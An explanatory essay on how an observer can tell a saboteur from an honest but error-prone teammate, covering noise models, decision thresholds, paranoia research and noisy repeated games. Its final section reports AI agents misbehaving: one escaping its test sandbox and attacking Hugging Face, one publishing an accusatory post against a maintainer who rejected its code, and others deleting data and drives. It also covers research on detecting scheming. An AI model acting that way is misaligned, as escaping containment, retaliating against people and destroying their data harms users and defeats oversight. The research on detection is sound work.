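Somewhat like Hanlon's razor, each innocent explanation that an observer adds to its model prevents some false accusations but causes it to miss some saboteurs. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey, warns that agents that appear irrational may be rational but deceptive. If the model includes enough innocent explanations, one will fit real sabotage, and the observer may mistake a competent saboteur for a clumsy teammate.

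### How excuses add up

Suppose the teammate at the chutes is a saboteur with β = 2. An observer that also assumes β = 2 suspects it after three left loads in a row, while one that allows for more clumsiness by assuming β = 0.5 needs ten. Because the saboteur occasionally makes right loads, the first observer takes about 4 loads on average to suspect it, and the second takes about 13.

Assuming more noise in a teammate's actions only delays a judgement of hostility, but allowing for other innocent explanations can prevent it. When the observer gave a 10% prior probability to the teammate having a false map, the probability of hostility could never rise above 9.1%. When the observer allowed for the teammate planning only a short way ahead, the probability of hostility after two harmful crates was 11% instead of 97%.

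Several excuses with low priors have the same effect as one with a high prior. Suppose the observer gives a prior of 4% to each of three possibilities: that a friend has the chutes the wrong way round, misunderstands the levers or is following an out-of-date instruction. Hostility has a prior of 1%. Because all three excuses predict the same loads as hostility, the probability of hostility can't exceed 1/(1 + 12), or 7.7%, however many left loads the observer sees.

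If those priors match the real frequencies, the observer is right to stay unsure, because 12 of every 13 teammates who behave this way are friends. The observer goes wrong when it adds explanations without checking how common they are.

### Two models of the same blunder

The observer's verdict also depends on the kind of noise it assumes. Under the Boltzmann rule, the worse an error is, the rarer it is. A constant-slip model assumes that every choice has the same chance of going wrong, whatever the stakes. Economists call such a slip a tremble, and perception researchers call it a lapse.

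In the table, the stakes are the difference in value to the team between the right chute and the left one. A hostile teammate has the opposite preference and makes mistakes at the same rate as a friendly one.

| | Boltzmann, β = 2 | Constant slip of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a friend errs, stakes of 0.5 | 27% | 12% |
| Chance that a friend errs, stakes of 3 | 0.25% | 12% |
| Odds favouring hostility after one error, stakes of 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 7.3 to 1 |
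| Odds favouring hostility after one error, stakes of 3 | 403 to 1 | 7.3 to 1 |
| Probability of hostility after one error at stakes of 3, from a prior of 1% | 80% | 7% |

After a single high-stakes blunder, one observer is ready to accuse the teammate, while the other is barely suspicious. The two models agree when the stakes are about 1, so the difference didn't show in the original chute example.

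The Boltzmann observer is too harsh on friends who misjudge the stakes. Suppose a load is worth 3 to the team, but a friend thinks it is worth only 0.5. The friend takes as much care as they would with any minor job and errs 27% of the time, while the observer expects an error rate of 0.25%. If every load is like this, the observer will at some point conclude, for 37% of such friends, that the friend is more likely hostile than not.

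The same observer is too lenient about small, repeated harm. Each wrong load adds β times the harm it does to the log-odds of hostility, so in an unbroken run of wrong loads only the total harm matters. Starting from a prior of 1%, the observer must see 2.3 units of harm before it thinks hostility is more likely than not. If each wrong load does 0.05 units of harm, that takes 46 wrong loads, compared with three for the constant-slip observer.

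It would help to check how well the observer's model fits the behaviour. At stakes of 0.05, the Boltzmann observer expects both friends and enemies to choose almost at random. After ten left loads in a row, it puts the probability of hostility at only 2.7%. But under its model, the chance of such a run is about 1 in 1,700 for a friend and 1 in 600 for an enemy, so neither hypothesis is credible. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* distinguishes between recognising behaviour already known to be suspect and behaviour that is merely abnormal. The run of small losses is abnormal, which justifies a closer look but doesn't show intent, since a friend with a fixed habit would produce it too.

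### How real mistakes depend on the stakes

In perception experiments, a single error can badly distort the results of a model that doesn't allow for slips. In *The psychometric function I*, Wichmann and Hill describe a person trying to detect a visual signal at six strengths, with 50 trials at each. At the highest strength, the person answers the first 49 trials correctly, then blinks on the last one and guesses wrong. A model that allows no slips can fit this error only if performance improves more slowly as the signal gets stronger, so its estimate of the slope falls from 1.045 to 0.560. If the model allows a small constant rate of slips, the estimate is 1.062, almost unchanged.

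Wichmann and Hill claimed that estimating the slip rate along with the other parameters makes the estimates essentially unbiased. Prins tried to replicate this and found systematic biases, so adding a slip rate to a model does not guarantee correct estimates.

A mixed model may describe people better than either kind of noise alone. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, fitted several models to the choices of 92 people, who each chose one gamble from each of 90 pairs. In the best-fitting model, people's preferences varied from choice to choice, and they also had a chance of a tremble that was the same whichever gambles they faced but fell with experience. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* uses a similar mixture for perception, and notes that slips are easiest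 to identify from errors on easy trials.

Suppose the observer adds a 1% chance of a slip in either direction to the Boltzmann rule. A blunder at stakes of 3 then favours hostility by about 79 to 1 instead of 403 to 1, and the probability of hostility rises to 45% instead of 80%. However high the stakes, one blunder can't favour hostility by more than 99 to 1, so it can raise the probability of hostility above 50% only if hostile teammates are more common than slips.

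Slip rates aren't really constant either. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained 17 rats to judge whether a series of clicks or flashes was fast or slow. The rats' slip rate averaged 21% with clicks alone, 17% with flashes alone and 6% with both. Changing the reward for one response changed only the slips associated with that response. The researchers suggest that the rats were trying out options whose value they were unsure of.

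People may make systematic mistakes almost as often when the stakes are high. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems that people often get wrong. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30, and others could earn 100 times as much, which was more than their typical monthly income. The larger bonus made students spend about 40% longer on each problem, but their accuracy showed no statistically detectable improvement in five of the six tasks. In the remaining task, the share of correct answers rose by about 10 percentage points. Even with the large bonus, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

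The Boltzmann rule predicts a very different result, because multiplying the stakes by 100 has the same effect as multiplying β by 100. Someone who chose the worse of two options 40% of the time at low stakes would practically never choose it at high stakes. The students presumably wanted to get the answers right but did not know how. Enke and colleagues point out that higher stakes often change behaviour in strategic games and in tasks that depend on preferences, so the rule may still suit some kinds of error.

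One of their problems is much like the observer's. In it, 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and a positive result is about 8 times as likely with cancer as without it. A woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, close to the constant-slip observer's 7% after one blunder. When the researchers presented such problems as probabilities, only 11% of answers came within five percentage points of the right one, and most people guessed too high, so a human observer with the right model of slips could still be much too suspicious.

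### What the pattern of errors can reveal

An observer can learn more about whether a teammate is hostile from when the teammate's errors occur and whom they hurt than from the number of errors, which rarely settles the question. Each suspicious pattern can also have an innocent cause.

| Pattern | Why it suggests hostility | Innocent processes that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are more common when they cost the team more | An enemy gains most from the costliest errors | Important tasks are harder, pressure harms performance, or the teammate has a false map |
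| Errors continue after correction | An enemy already knew what was right | The teammate misunderstood, disbelieved the correction or lacks the skill |
| Errors harm the team but not the teammate's other aims | The teammate can do the task when it wants to | The teammate gets more practice or feedback in its own work |

The first pattern separates hostility from both kinds of noise. As the stakes rise from 0.5 to 3, a hostile teammate with β = 2 raises its share of wrong loads from 73% to 99.75%. Over the same range, a Boltzmann-rational friend errs less often as the stakes rise, and a constant slipper's error rate stays the same. But a friend with a false map has the same rising error rate as the hostile teammate, because it takes most care to use the chute it wrongly believes is right when the stakes are highest.

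Errors can also seem to follow the stakes when high-stakes decisions are harder. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out perfect play. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top tournament players. The position's difficulty predicted blunders much better than the player's skill or remaining time.

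A simple formula roughly fits their results:

P(blunder) = b / (b + c × (1 − b)),

where b is the share of available moves that are blunders, and c is how many times as likely the player is to choose a given sound move as a given blunder. The best fit was a c of about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. According to the formula, amateurs blunder 2.8% of the time when 30% of the moves are blunders, and top players blunder 8.3% of the time when 90% are. An observer that ignored the positions would think the amateurs were better. Anderson and colleagues connect this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain performance by a person's qualities instead of their situation.

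In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples given, the player could force a win and do no worse than draw, so a deliberate blunder would have gained nothing. A competent teammate can therefore make a surprising mistake in good faith, and the observer should ask how often other competent people make the same one.

Health service managers use NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) when a safety incident raises concerns about a member of staff. They first ask whether colleagues with similar experience would have acted the same way, and whether the person had the relevant training and supervision. They then ask whether workable, accepted protocols covered the action. The third question is about recklessness, wilful neglect or intent to harm, and later questions cover health and mitigating circumstances. The previous guide, in a copy released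 by EPUT, an NHS trust, started with intent to harm.

The order in which people consider explanations matters because they may stop at the first one that seems good enough, whereas an observer using Bayes' rule would compare them all. Starting with innocent explanations therefore risks missing a saboteur whose errors resemble colleagues' honest mistakes. NHS England partly guards against this by telling managers to continue to the later questions if they still suspect recklessness, neglect or malice.

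Errors that persist after correction are stronger evidence of hostile intent if the teammate has shown that it understood the correction and can do the task. The students in Nairobi tried harder when more money was at stake and still failed, so even a sincere teammate may keep making errors after being told to be more careful.

The teammate's work for itself can be as revealing as its work for the team. Suppose it sends ten loads for the team and ten of its own, and the right chute is best for both. It misdirects eight of the team's loads but only one of its own. If the teammate is either hostile with β = 2 or a generally clumsy friend with β = 0.2, the team's loads favour hostility by about 10 to 1. The teammate's own loads favour it by a further 18 to 1, because a generally clumsy friend would have misdirected more of them. But if the teammate sees where its own loads land and never sees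 where the team's land, it could have learned to avoid errors only in its own work. The rats had no team to harm, and their slips also varied with their own rewards.

People judge a failure differently depending on whether they see it as a matter of ability or character. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) describes research on this difference. People believe that a capable person sometimes performs badly, so they give little weight to one poor performance. They also believe that an honest person never acts dishonestly, so they give a single dishonest act a lot of weight. This resembles using a constant-slip model for competence and a steep Boltzmann model for integrity. An observer may therefore excuse a wrong load too easily after classing it as a failure of competence, or condemn it too quickly after classing it as a failure of integrity.

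In the paper's two experiments, apologies repaired trust better than denials when the alleged failure concerned competence, while denials worked better when it concerned integrity. How convincing a response seems therefore depends partly on what the observer already believes about the failure, so its persuasiveness is poor evidence of what happened.

### How much suspicion justifies action

Even a perfect model leaves some doubt, so the observer has to decide how much suspicion is enough. Let p be the probability that the teammate is hostile, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of a missed saboteur. Accusing the teammate has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not accusing it has an expected cost of p × M. Accusing is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

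p > F / (F + M).

Suppose expelling a friend loses the team 20 units of reward and keeping an enemy loses it 80. The threshold is then 20/(20 + 80), or 20%. The table shows the results of different rules for 100,000 teammates, of whom 1,000 are hostile. Every teammate has β = 2, and the observer watches ten loads by each.

| Accuse after at least | Cooperative teammates accused | Saboteurs missed | Total cost |
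|---|---|---|---|
| 5 left loads | 357 | 0.4 | 7,173 |
| 6 left loads | 39 | 4 | 1,065 |
| 7 left loads | 3 | 23 | 1,931 |
| 8 left loads | 0.1 | 107 | 8,563 |

Six left loads out of ten give a 36% probability of hostility and five give only 1%, so the 20% threshold requires six, which is the rule whose errors do the least harm overall. The earlier threshold of 50% requires seven, which makes sense only if the two errors are equally harmful.

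An observer with the wrong model does badly even with the right threshold. If it assumes β = 0.5, its estimate doesn't reach 20% until it has seen nine left loads out of ten. It accuses almost no friends but misses 339 of the 1,000 saboteurs, for a total loss of about 27,000.

The choice of noise model matters less if one kind of error is much worse than the other. After one blunder at stakes of 3, the Boltzmann observer accuses the teammate if missing a saboteur is more than about a quarter as bad as making a false accusation. The constant-slip observer does so only if it is more than 13.5 times as bad. Between these limits, the two observers make opposite decisions on the same evidence.

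Plan recognition is the task of inferring an agent's plan from its actions. *Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2007) ranks explanations by their probability multiplied by their cost to the observer. In its example, an airport passenger bends down, and the system assigns a 60% probability to picking something up and 40% to putting down a bag. Picking something up has a cost of 0, while putting down a bag has a cost of 10 because a bag left behind could be dangerous. The expected costs are 0 and 4, so the system ranks putting down a bag first, even though it is less likely.

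Their method also adds up penalties for repeated acts. They simulated 100 safe drivers and 100 dangerous ones who zigzagged between lanes, with a sensor that reported the wrong lane 10% of the time. Each apparent lane change carried a penalty of 10, weighted by its probability, and the system totalled these over 20 observations. With an alarm threshold of 50, it caught all the dangerous drivers and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones. A higher threshold flags fewer safe drivers, but one set too high misses dangerous ones. The test was easy, since the system had an accurate model of how drivers behave and the two groups drove very differently.

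Weighting the possible harm by its probability also avoids the opposite mistake of always assuming the worst. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka describe an earlier system for simulated air combat that assumed an ambiguous turn meant the opponent was firing a missile, however unlikely that was. This caused problems, and its designers had to add rules to control it. The newer method assumes that an agent doesn't change its behaviour because it is being watched, but a saboteur might well do so.

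How much harm a missed saboteur does depends on how the team works. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of AI agents ranked items by their usefulness for survival. One member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the result, but the teams' performance barely fell. The paper suggests that group discussion diluted the saboteur's influence, just as it diluted the influence of real experts. At the chutes, nobody else helps decide where a load goes, so a saboteur does its full damage.

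The threshold also depends on which action the observer is considering. With a 10% prior for a false map, hostility never becomes probable enough to justify expelling the teammate at the costs above. But after three left loads, there is a 98% chance that the teammate is either hostile or has a false map, and a teammate of either kind will probably keep loading left. Locking the left chute would stop the losses either way. The observer would still need to know the teammate's intent before trusting it with other work.

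## Misread mistakes in repeated games

The teammates at the chutes behave the same way whatever the observer thinks of them. In real teams, people change how they treat a colleague they suspect, and the colleague may respond in kind. Researchers study this with repeated games, in which each player judges the other's last move before choosing their own. The simplest experiments leave out the response and only ask people to judge a partner's motives.

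### Rating an unfair split

In a dictator game, one player (the dictator) divides some money, and the other (the receiver) has to accept the result. A dictator who keeps everything may want the money, or may want the receiver to go without. The act is the same either way, as it was for the self-interested and hostile teammates at the chutes.

For *Paranoia and the social representation of others*, Raihani and Bell (2017) gave 3,229 people an online questionnaire about paranoid thoughts. At least five days later, 1,274 of them played one round of a dictator game as receivers, and 1,123 watched a round between two other players. The dictator could either split 50 cents equally or end up with all of it. Participants then rated, from 1 to 100, how much the dictator wanted to earn more and how much to reduce the receiver's bonus.

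People mostly attributed the dictators' decisions to self-interest (average rating 72.5) rather than harmful intent (20.5). Harm ratings were higher when the dictator was unfair, and also when the dictator took money that started with the receiver. An increase of two standard deviations in paranoia multiplied the odds of a higher harm rating by about 2.3, compared with 1.8 for an unfair decision.

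Paranoia raised harm ratings about as much for fair dictators as for unfair ones. It also raised them as much among observers, who had nothing to lose, as among receivers, although Raihani and Bell had expected a stronger effect in receivers. They concluded that paranoia involves a negative view of other people in general, not only a sense of being under threat. In Bayesian terms, this looks like a higher prior probability of hostility.

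In *Paranoia, sensitization and social inference* (2020), Barnby, Deeley and colleagues had receivers play six rounds with each of three partners, because a single round can't show how people revise their judgements. One partner always split the money equally, one always took everything, and one did either with equal probability. Across two studies, with a combined sample of 1,754, more paranoid people gave higher harm ratings and tended to reach high ones sooner, but their self-interest ratings were no different from other people's. Participants also rated the unfair partner as more harmful if they had met a fairer partner first.

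### How much a single act reveals

In *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent*, Barnby, Bell and colleagues (2020) fitted a Bayesian model to these ratings. The model represents a participant's beliefs as probabilities on a grid, with nine levels of harmful intent and nine of self-interest. Four parameters describe the participant's starting beliefs, two for each motive: the level the participant thinks most likely, and how uncertain the participant is about it. A fifth sets how far experience with one partner carries over to the next.

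The sixth parameter, uΠ, is uncertainty about the partner's policy, meaning how loosely the participant thinks a partner's actions follow from its motives. The model starts from a general table of how likely each division of the money is for each combination of motives. The participant's own version is

P(division | motives) ∝ (general probability)^(1/uΠ),

plus a tiny constant for lapses. After each round, the model updates the grid by Bayes' rule. A higher uΠ flattens the probabilities, so each act says less about the partner.

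Raising uΠ has the same effect as lowering β in the Boltzmann rule. At the chutes, an observer who assumed β = 2 and then applied a uΠ of 4 would be using a β of 0.5, so each load would change the observer's log-odds by 0.5 instead of 2.

More paranoid participants had a higher uΠ, and people with a higher uΠ also gave higher harm ratings and lower self-interest ratings. A possible explanation is that an observer who expects noise is slower to be reassured, although the same observer should also be slower to see malice in an unfair act. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% probability that a teammate is hostile and then sees three right loads. The probability falls to 0.2% with a uΠ of 1, but only to 18% with a uΠ of 4. Paranoid participants also tended to start with a stronger expectation of harm, and a high uΠ would help that expectation persist despite a partner's good behaviour.

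Raihani and Bell describe an experiment by Freeman and colleagues that fits this account. People read stories in which someone caused the same harm either deliberately or by accident. Those high in paranoia were more likely than others to see intent in the accident, but less likely to see it in the deliberate act. We would expect both results from a suspicious reader who gives little weight to the details.

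In *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia* (Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis, 2022), 693 participants played 20 rounds with a partner who was fair or unfair 80% of the time and switched to the opposite after round 10. More paranoid participants again had a higher uΠ and a stronger initial expectation of harm. They also changed their harm ratings less after the switch. According to the model, they explained the change by revising their view of the partner's self-interest.

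In the earlier experiment, people who were more paranoid lowered their harm ratings slightly more over six rounds with a consistently fair partner. The difference was under one point on the 100-point scale, so it is weak evidence against the later result, but it suggests that paranoid judgements aren't rigid in every setting.

The researchers measured both paranoia and how noisy people expected their partners to be, but changed neither, so these results don't show that either one causes the other. The link is also weak, with a partial correlation of 0.12 in the 2022 data. Someone who has often been mistreated might score high on the questionnaire and have good reason to expect harm, and Raihani and Bell acknowledge that they couldn't separate this from unfounded fear. The experiments also did not measure the dictators' real motives, so a high harm rating is not necessarily a mistake.

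The meaning of uΠ is uncertain too. Barnby and colleagues point out that their data can't distinguish a participant who expects erratic partners from one who gives erratic ratings. The 2022 study adds to this worry, because its more paranoid participants also chose more noisily in a card game with no partner.

Suspicion seems to affect how people act. Raihani and Bell cite work by Ellett and colleagues in which more paranoid people played more competitively in a prisoner's dilemma, and distrust predicted this better than self-interest did. If the partner can respond, a misjudgement may affect both players.

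### Why tit-for-tat can't survive slips

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the standard payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points in any single round, but players who meet repeatedly can do better by rewarding cooperation. The best-known strategy for doing this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

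Now suppose each intended move has a small probability ε of being reversed. One player means to cooperate but defects by accident. The partner copies the defection in the next round, the first player copies the partner's defection in the round after, and the two take turns punishing each other until another slip interrupts them. If that slip turns a cooperative move into a defection, both players end up defecting.

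A smaller error rate only delays the damage. In round n, a tit-for-tat player facing another cooperates with probability

½ + ½ × (1 − 2ε)^n,

which falls towards a half for any ε above zero. At 5% error it reaches 60% by round 15, and at 1% by round 80. In the long run the four outcomes are equally common, and each player earns an average of 2.25 per round instead of 3. Mahadew and Shock credit Molander with showing in 1985 that arbitrarily small error rates make tit-for-tat collapse.

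The traditional remedy is to forgive some defections without asking what caused them. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates with a fixed probability after a defection. If both players forgive one defection in three, then with a 5% error rate they each cooperate 87.5% of the time in the long run, up from 50% without forgiveness.

*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studies a version of the game in which players take turns and can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other player 3. The Forgiver strategy defects once after a defection and then offers cooperation again, whatever the partner did in the meantime. The table gives total payoffs over 100 rounds with 5% error.

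| Strategy | Against itself | Against a constant defector | What the defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 104.5 | 5.1 | 24.8 |
| Forgiver | 174.8 | −36.1 | 148.4 |
| Always cooperate | 190.0 | −80.0 | 280.0 |

Forgiver recovers most of what tit-for-tat loses to slips, but a constant defector earns six times as much from Forgiver as from tit-for-tat. Whether forgiving is worthwhile depends on how valuable cooperation is. Zagorsky and colleagues simulated 10,000 populations, each starting with a random mixture of strategies that spread according to their payoffs. When cooperating gave the other player a payoff of 3, 77% of the populations settled into a cooperative mixture made up mostly of Forgiver. When it gave 2, only 33% did, and most of the rest ended up with a strategy that never forgives.

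A player that forgives defections at a fixed rate is as lenient with a partner who has often cheated as with one who has long cooperated. If it could tell slips from deliberate defections, it could forgive only the slips.

### Intentions as hidden states

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built a player designed to do this. It treats the game as a POMDP, the type of decision problem used earlier for the student looking for lunch. The hidden states are what the two players meant to do, and the observations are what they did. The player is given ε and learns from experience how its partner tends to react. A comparison player treats every observed move as intended, so it cannot represent a partner who meant well but slipped.

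Let p be the probability, before the partner moves, that it means to cooperate. If the player then sees a defection, Bayes' rule gives

P(meant to cooperate | defected) = ε × p / (ε × p + (1 − ε) × (1 − p)).

This is above a half when p > 1 − ε, that is, when deliberate defections are rarer than slips. The slips follow the constant-slip model, not the Boltzmann rule, and the cut-off of a half assumes that wrongly forgiving and wrongly blaming are equally bad.

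At 5% noise, the player must be at least 95% sure beforehand that its partner intends to cooperate if it is to forgive a single defection. It must also have the noise rate right. If the player is 95.4% sure and the true rate is 5%, the probability that a defection was deliberate is 48%, but a player that wrongly assumed a rate of 1% would put it at 83%.

A player can also judge several rounds together. Suppose it sees k defections in h rounds and compares two hypotheses: that the partner meant to cooperate throughout, with prior probability p^h, or that it meant to defect throughout. Each defection multiplies the odds of hostility by (1 − ε)/ε, and each cooperative move divides them by the same amount. The player therefore attributes the defections to noise as long as

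k < ½ × (h + ln(p^h / (1 − p^h)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε)).

With equal prior odds, the limit is half the rounds. The more trusting the prior, the higher the limit. For five rounds at 5% noise and a p of 0.954, the limit is 2.7, so the player can excuse two defections.

This test leaves out partners who defect on purpose only some of the time. Mahadew and Shock also consider them, and including them lowers the limit to one defection in five at 5% noise. Two defections are then more likely to include a deliberate one.

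### When both players infer intent

The researchers first ran games of 1,000 rounds to tune the players. They then ran games of 5,000 rounds, repeating each condition 30 times. The table shows how often both players cooperated in the 1,000-round games, when each player faced a copy of itself.

| Noise | Both infer intent | Both take moves at face value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
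| 10% | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Inferring intent helps at low noise but hurts at high noise. In the longer games, the pair that inferred intent cooperated in 80% of rounds at 5% noise, 60% at 10% and only 25% at 15%.

The collapse begins when one player defects by mistake and the other, concluding that the defection was probably deliberate, defects on purpose. The first player correctly infers hostile intent and retaliates. Both players add these deliberate defections to their records of how the partner behaves, which lowers p and makes the next mistake harder to forgive. Only the first judgement is wrong. An investigator examining the later rounds would find real hostility on both sides and might never discover that it began with an accident.

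The values of p that the players had learned after 500 rounds show the effect.

| Noise | Learned p | p needed to forgive one defection | Probability that a defection was a slip | p^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 0.95 | 52% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.90 | 52% | 0.61 |
| 15% | 0.761 | 0.85 | 36% | 0.26 |

Even at the lower noise levels, the players forgive by a narrow margin. The last column is the probability that the partner keeps intending to cooperate for five rounds, the number of rounds these players plan ahead. Mahadew and Shock argue that cooperation collapses when this falls below a half. By then the players can still tell slips from hostility quite well, but their partners really are hostile much of the time. These probabilities closely match the cooperation rates of 80%, 60% and 25%, though the researchers warn that three points can't establish a general rule.

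The players are also wrong about each other's rationality, because each assumes that the other follows a fixed rule when both are learning. In *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) similarly point out that two of their Bayesian players can't settle on a correct belief about each other, because neither has a fixed strategy.

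Mahadew and Shock report that inferring intent has a consistent advantage against tit-for-tat, whose rule never changes, with no sudden collapse. The tuning games make the contrast with two intent-inferring players look less sharp. At 15% noise, the intent-inferring player and tit-for-tat both cooperated in 38% of rounds, about the same as the 37% for two intent-inferring players. At 20% noise, the figures were 24% with tit-for-tat and 13% for two intent-inferring players. The loop between two intent-inferring players probably does reduce cooperation further, but noise alone causes much of the loss.

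Players were more resilient when they learned more slowly. At 5% noise, pairs that updated their model of the partner every 50 rounds cooperated 82% of the time, while pairs that updated every 5 rounds cooperated only 16% of the time because they reacted to every run of bad luck. Starting with the expectation that the partner returns cooperation also helped. At 15% noise, it kept cooperation at 71%, compared with 26% for players that started with no particular expectation. Two players that always meant to cooperate would reach only 72%, since at least one of them would slip in the other rounds.

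Besides inferring intent, the players chose moves partly for what they would reveal about the partner, which led them to try cooperating when they were unsure. When they inferred intent without this curiosity, they cooperated with tit-for-tat less than 20% of the time at any noise level above zero. Inferring intent made little difference in the stag hunt, where nobody gains by betraying a cooperative partner, so a player has less need to know why its partner defected.

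### Recognising retaliation

A player caught in the loop could escape by realising that its partner is retaliating. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a player that can do this, which they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values outcomes as

own payoff + (partner's payoff) × (probability that the partner is also a Reciprocator).

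It therefore cares about its partner only to the extent that it believes the partner cares in the same conditional way. It also considers other types, such as selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and altruistic players, who always value everyone's payoff equally.

To interpret a refusal to cooperate, the Reciprocator has to consider what its partner believes about it. This could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the chain by assuming that both players have seen the same moves and know this. Each can then work out the other's beliefs from the shared history.

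Suppose Alice and Bob are both Reciprocators who take turns choosing whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. Each initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is a Reciprocator, a 25% chance that they are selfish, and a 25% chance that they are altruistic, and 5% of moves are mistakes. If Alice doesn't give on the first move, Bob's probability that she is selfish rises from 25% to 86%.

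Suppose Bob moves first and refuses by accident. Alice becomes 86% sure that he is selfish, so she refuses too. Bob can work out that a Reciprocator in her position would do the same, so his probability that she is selfish rises only to 33%, and his probability that she is a Reciprocator rises to 66%. That is high enough for him to give on his next turn, which returns Alice's beliefs about him to where they started without either player having to forgive at random.

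In simulations of evolving populations, simple cooperative strategies broke down once more than 10% of moves were errors, while the Reciprocator still did best at two to three times that rate. It also became more forgiving as it became more confident in its partner, so early errors did more harm than late ones.

These results are hard to compare with the collapse between 10% and 15%, which looks much worse, because the two studies measured different things. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues counted which strategy became most common in a population, often after short games, while Mahadew and Shock measured how often a fixed pair cooperated over thousands of rounds. Nobody has yet put the two players in the same game. The Reciprocator also starts by expecting reciprocity, which made a large difference in Mahadew and Shock's tests. Its list of possible partners always included every type in the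 simulation, so it never met a partner its model couldn't describe.

The Reciprocator copes less well when players see different things. In one set of simulations, players met only once but could watch everyone else's games. Cooperation survived when more than 20% of moves were slips, provided enough of the games were public. It failed when players misperceived only 7.5% of moves. Everyone sees a slip and revises their beliefs in the same way. After a misperception, one player believes it has witnessed a betrayal and assumes the others saw it too. It may then withhold help from an innocent player, and observers who saw nothing wrong will take that as selfishness.

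## Telling malfunction from intent in AI agents

An AI agent, a program that can take actions such as editing files or sending emails, sometimes does something its users didn't want. They then have to decide whether it misunderstood them or was pursuing some other aim. Researchers call the most worrying possibility scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the people the agent works for.

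An AI agent also has an operator, the person or company that deployed it, so investigators may have to work out the intentions of both. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classifies harm by what the operator intended. One of its examples is a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the autonomous attack but couldn't tell who was behind it. OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected. An agent OpenAI was testing had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This explanation clears the operator of hostile intent but doesn't establish what the agent was trying to do.

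### Incidents that users reported

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for scheming outside the laboratory by collecting 3.4 million posts published on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, used a word that suggested scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A weaker language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, discarded about 95% of them. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining 183,420 posts and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9.

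The scoring instructions included a version of Hanlon's razor: if in doubt between scheming and a mundane error, choose mundane error. A post counted as an incident if it scored at least 5, which required a transcript or screenshot and a scheming-related explanation that was more plausible than a mundane one. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents, of which 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. The researchers call the incidents "scheming-related" because many involved disobedience without concealment, or concealment without disobedience.

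Assuming error by default makes sense when counting cases, because false alarms would inflate the count, but it makes less sense for a user deciding whether to leave an agent in charge of a database. That user should weigh the harm each possible mistake could do, and might reasonably restrict the agent on evidence that scored only 3.

Two experts rated 52 of the posts to check the scoring. Their scores agreed with each other at 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the model's scores agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores and so was less noisy than either expert's scores alone.

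Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list several possible causes, including more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in what people report and a greater tendency to scheme. They can't separate these without knowing how many tasks agents carried out. If people gave agents a billion tasks in those five months, and an honest error looked like scheming in one task in a million, honest errors alone would produce 1,000 such cases, more than the study found.

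In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which weren't designed to produce such behaviour, so it seems unlikely that the owner had told it to act this way. A simple slip is also a poor explanation, because the agent had taken several steps towards getting its code accepted.

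The most damaging incidents were often weaker evidence of intent. Claude Code, a coding agent, deleted infrastructure that held two and a half years of student submissions. Google's Antigravity, asked to clear a cache, erased a user's entire drive. An agent that thinks it is clearing a cache has no reason to be careful, however much the drive contains. An observer using the Boltzmann rule would still take such damaging errors as strong evidence of hostility, because the rule assumes that a friend is most careful when the most is at stake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that misread instructions or a failure to foresee consequences may explain the database deletions better than scheming.

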